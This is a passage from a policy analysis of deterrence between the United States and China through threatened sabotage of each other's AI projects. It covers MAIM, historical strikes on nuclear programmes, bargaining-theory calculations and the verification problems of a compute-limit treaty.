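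In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the country concerned, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests differed from theirs. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences to stop a programme they find threatening enough. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they found that some attacks delayed a programme and others made little difference.

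In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. The Soviets showed no interest, President Johnson's advisers decided against acting alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons then, so an American threat to bomb Chinese data centres now would be hard to believe unless the United States thought its own survival was at stake.

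### Retaliation and the reward for restraint

Iraq, Syria and Iran could do only limited harm to the states that attacked them, but China could destroy American cities. It could also attack American data centres, which the United States needs for much more than frontier research. Delaney expects fear of escalation to be one of the main reasons China might not attack either, especially if Washington had promised severe retaliation.

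Mazarr argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both being ready to strike first. In an earlier commentary, he, Rehman and Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so closely that a mistake could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. In their view, states will be tempted to attack anyway, and agreed steps of escalation would at least give them chances to stop. They add that MAIM does not require a state to know who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage deters a state no matter who poses that risk. That may be true of a state deciding whether to start a project. But after an anonymous attack, the target cannot tell what it did to provoke the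 attack or how to prevent the next one, and it may blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks superintelligence will develop gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will force either country to strike or submit. Under his proposal, each country would also defend, disperse and conceal its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making American AI infrastructure more resilient, and do not try to limit the pace of AI development.

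Concealing data centres would make a compute limit almost impossible to verify. Under a limit, each country would have to declare its chips, and preferably concentrate them, which would give its rival a list of targets. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside. But few governments would deliberately leave their most valuable computers open to foreign spies, who could steal the models as well as watch them. A state could defend its declared sites openly instead of hiding them, and inspectors could still count the chips.

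The target also needs to know that it will be safe if it complies. As Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a warning to stop or be shot works only if the person who stops is not shot anyway. The draft treaty offers some assurance by requiring an attacker to say when it will stop, but the attacker's own conduct would matter more. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, and to be more willing to slow down if China slowed down too. A threat of sabotage therefore works better alongside reciprocal limits than with a demand for one-sided restraint.

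### A threat that may fade as well

In bargaining theory, a preventive attack is the costly outcome that a commitment problem can produce. In the two-period example, waiting was worth at most 1.2 to the supplier because its share would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. A chip cutoff might not prevent that fall, but an attack might. If it keeps the supplier's later share at 0.7 with probability q and costs c, the supplier prefers it to waiting when:

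0.7 + 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) − c > 1.2, or q > (0.2 + c) / 0.4

If the cost is 0.1, attacking is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to work. If the cost is 0.2 or more, attacking is never worthwhile. A serious chance of nuclear war would raise the cost far above 0.2, so attacking makes sense only to a government that expects to lose nearly everything by waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could create that fear. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even a large AI lead. If so, the fear is exaggerated, though leaders might still act on it.

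The ability to attack a rival's AI projects could also help hold an agreement together without any attack taking place. If the supplier could still secure 0.5 in the second period because of this ability, it could accept a deal it would otherwise have refused. China could gain the same assurance from its own ability to disrupt American projects.

Threats of sabotage can keep restraining two countries only if both remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists such threats as one way states might restrain each other, and says the stability of this arrangement depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to do damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security, partly developed with AI, could make covert sabotage infeasible and leave only missile strikes, which it describes as dangerously unstable. A government that saw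 its covert options disappearing would have a reason to use them early, much as German leaders in 1914 feared waiting while Russia grew stronger.

The threat can also fail if it is too weak. In a post about countries outside its proposed treaty, MIRI acknowledges that states with their own computing hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop a forbidden project. The United States would be such a state, and so would China if it had its own chip factories. To keep the threat effective, each would have to leave its largest data centres where the other could sabotage them for as long as the limit lasted, which under the draft treaty could be decades.
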